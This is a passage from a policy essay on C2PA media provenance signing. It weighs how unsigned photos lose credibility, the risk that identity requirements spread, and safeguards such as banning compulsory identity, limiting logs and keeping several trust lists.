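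The result also depends on the reader starting at even odds. A reader who was 90% sure that a picture was genuine would still put the chance at 47% after learning that it was unsigned.

Other evidence can make up for a missing signature, but the more genuine videos are signed, the stronger it has to be. If 90% of them were signed, going unsigned would divide the odds that a video is genuine by ten. Suppose a newsroom matches the buildings in a witness's unsigned video to satellite images and finds a second witness, and that this evidence is 20 times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake. Starting from even odds, the evidence would raise the chance that the video is genuine to 95% today, but to only 67% if 90% of genuine videos were signed. Newsrooms can do this work for an important video, but a platform sorting millions of uploads won't.

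None of the four labelling laws requires platforms to show unsigned media less often, so that part of the worry is still a prediction. It is plausible, because some supporters of signing want unsigned pictures to stand out. Goedecke argues that C2PA will succeed only when an unsigned photograph is "rare and suspicious", and thinks future laws might require tags on all images.

Goedecke reassures whistleblowers that they can strip the record, and that a signature can protect them from the accusation that AI made their picture. Both are true, but a whistleblower can't have both protections at once. Stripping the record would make the picture suspicious in the world Goedecke hopes for, while keeping an ordinary record could lead an investigator to the camera. One-use certificates or zero-knowledge proofs would help, because a whistleblower could then keep a signature that doesn't identify them.

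### Adding names to the record

C2PA removed identity from its core standard in version 2.0 (Quinn, 2025). But CAWG's optional identity assertion can still be added to the same manifest, and WITNESS is right that a government could require it without changing the standard.

Techdirt argues that adding identity requirements to compulsory watermarking would be "trivial" and so, in practice, "close to inevitable". It sees such requirements as a mirror image of age-check laws, which make people prove who they are before viewing certain content.

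The comparison with age checks is fair, because democracies do pass identity rules for the internet. But many technically trivial measures are never adopted, and the laws so far have kept names out of the marks. A government that wants names can also get them without C2PA, as China does by making people register their accounts.

However, C2PA's signed records would make an identity rule easier to enforce, even though they don't create the power to demand names. Justice Scalia favoured signatures on leaflets partly because officials can see at once that a name is missing. A platform's software could check every upload for an identity assertion just as easily, and the name would stay with the file after it left the country.

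Intel and Google withdrew earlier schemes that customers or other companies could refuse, which is somewhat reassuring. This is a reason to keep alternatives open, but printers still add tracking dots, so we can't assume that every harmful scheme will fail.

### How names could become expected without a law

The argument also works without a government. Suppose there are five equally large groups of photographers, whose pictures are genuine 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time. Viewers can look up the record of any photographer who gives a name. If nobody does, viewers give every picture a 50% chance of being genuine. The two most reliable groups then gain by naming themselves. This lowers the average for everyone else to 30%, so the middle group gains by doing the same, and then the 30% group does too. Only the least reliable group stays unnamed, and viewers give unnamed pictures a 10%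 chance of being genuine.

Each photographer who gives their name does so freely, but together they make those who stay anonymous look as if they have something to hide. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described it in 1981, for sellers deciding whether to disclose the quality of their goods.

People who can't safely give their names slow the process down because they keep the unnamed group's average up. If half of each group is in danger and stays unnamed, the unravelling stops when viewers' trust in unnamed pictures has fallen to about 41%. If only one photographer in 20 is in danger, it stops at about 18%, and an unnamed photographer whose pictures are genuine 90% of the time would be trusted as little as a habitual forger.

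Real viewers are less calculating than this, and a stranger's name tells them little. But platforms and picture agencies keep track records and could easily reward accounts with verified names. The best remedy is for checking tools to display the history of a pseudonymous key, so that a track record doesn't depend on a name.

An affiliation can serve the same purpose if a newsroom signs for a witness. According to IPTC's *Media Provenance*, its certificates for verified news publishers are open to any publisher.

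### Which safeguards would help

Six safeguards could interrupt the argument at different points. They vary a lot in how much they would achieve.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on requiring identity to publish | Compulsory names | A hostile government won't adopt it |
| No penalty for unsigned media | Platforms hiding unsigned files | Hard to detect, and readers can still be suspicious |
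| Identity in a separate record | Names spreading by default or by accident | A law can require both records |
| Random non-signing | Platforms blocking every unsigned file | Small amounts barely affect readers' trust |
| Limits on logs | Tracing a mark to an account | Copies made before deletion |
| More than one trust list | One organisation deciding who is credible | Platforms may all use the same list |

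The most direct protection is a ban on requiring people to identify themselves to publish. It should cover platforms and software companies as well as governments, because a photographer rejected by every large platform is hardly better off than one silenced by law. It needs an exception for people who claim to be somebody in particular, so that a platform can ask for proof from an account that presents itself as Reuters. The ban should also let courts order a company to identify someone in a particular case, such as the classmate's deepfake.

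Such a law does nothing for people whose own government wants their names. C2PA could help a little by requiring every approved signing product to work without a name. A government that demanded names would then force companies to choose between its market and C2PA approval. If they chose the market, journalists in that country would lose their trusted signatures, so the requirement would harm the people it was meant to protect. It is still worth having, because it would stop companies from demanding names when no law requires them to.

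Guaranteeing that platforms won't penalise unsigned media is harder. A platform can promise not to demote unsigned posts and get the same result by promoting signed ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts are signed and all have equal weight. Doubling the weight of the signed posts would cut the unsigned posts' share of attention from 10% to about 5%. A useful rule would cover promotion as well as demotion, and let outside auditors test the ranking system with matched pairs of posts. It could also require neutral wording, such as "no provenance record" instead of "unverified". Readers could still draw their own conclusions from a missing signature, so the rule would protect the reach of unsigned posts more than their credibility.

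Keeping identity in a separate record takes little effort, and C2PA and the EU's Code of Practice have both moved in that direction. But if the name is in the same manifest as the main record, its hash stays in the claim after an editor deletes the name, which leaves evidence that something was there. It would be safer to put the name in its own manifest or file that the main record doesn't mention, and software should create it only when the user asks.

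Random non-signing would copy the holdback that Google's engineers proposed for web browsers. Cameras would leave a fraction *h* of photographs unsigned. If every other genuine photograph were signed and no fakes were, the chance that an unsigned picture was genuine would be

h / (1 + h)

If cameras leave 5% of photographs unsigned at random, the chance is about 5%, and at 10% it is 9%. To raise it to a third, they would have to leave half of all photographs unsigned, which would ruin the system for everyone who wanted a signature. Leaving a small share unsigned might still discourage platforms from blocking all unsigned files, but only if photographers accepted losing records at random. Letting people easily switch off signing for a single picture, without an account, would achieve much of the same benefit without annoying anyone.

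Limits on logs address a different danger, that a mark with no name in it can still be traced to someone's account. They work even if the photographer or the AI user doesn't know about them. Deleting entries after 30 days instead of a year reduces the number of traceable files at any moment by 92%. It also makes it harder for victims who complain late to trace a file. A company could reduce that problem by preserving a file's entry when someone reports it, instead of keeping every entry. Limits on logs are among the most useful safeguards for AI tools, though they can't remove a name from a file that already contains one.

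Having more than one trust list would make it harder for a single organisation to exclude anonymous signers. Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on C2PA's official list in 2026. C2PA already allows extra lists, but Quinn notes that each toolmaker decides whether to accept them. A press freedom group could run a list for pseudonymous photographers, and a platform could accept their signatures alongside those of camera makers.

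Extra lists can also make things worse. A government could publish one that admits only journalists who have registered their names, then require local platforms to use it. This would bring about WITNESS's scenario, which extra lists were supposed to prevent. At least one list that large platforms accept needs to be open to people who don't give their names, as Let's Encrypt's certificates are to the owners of anonymous websites.
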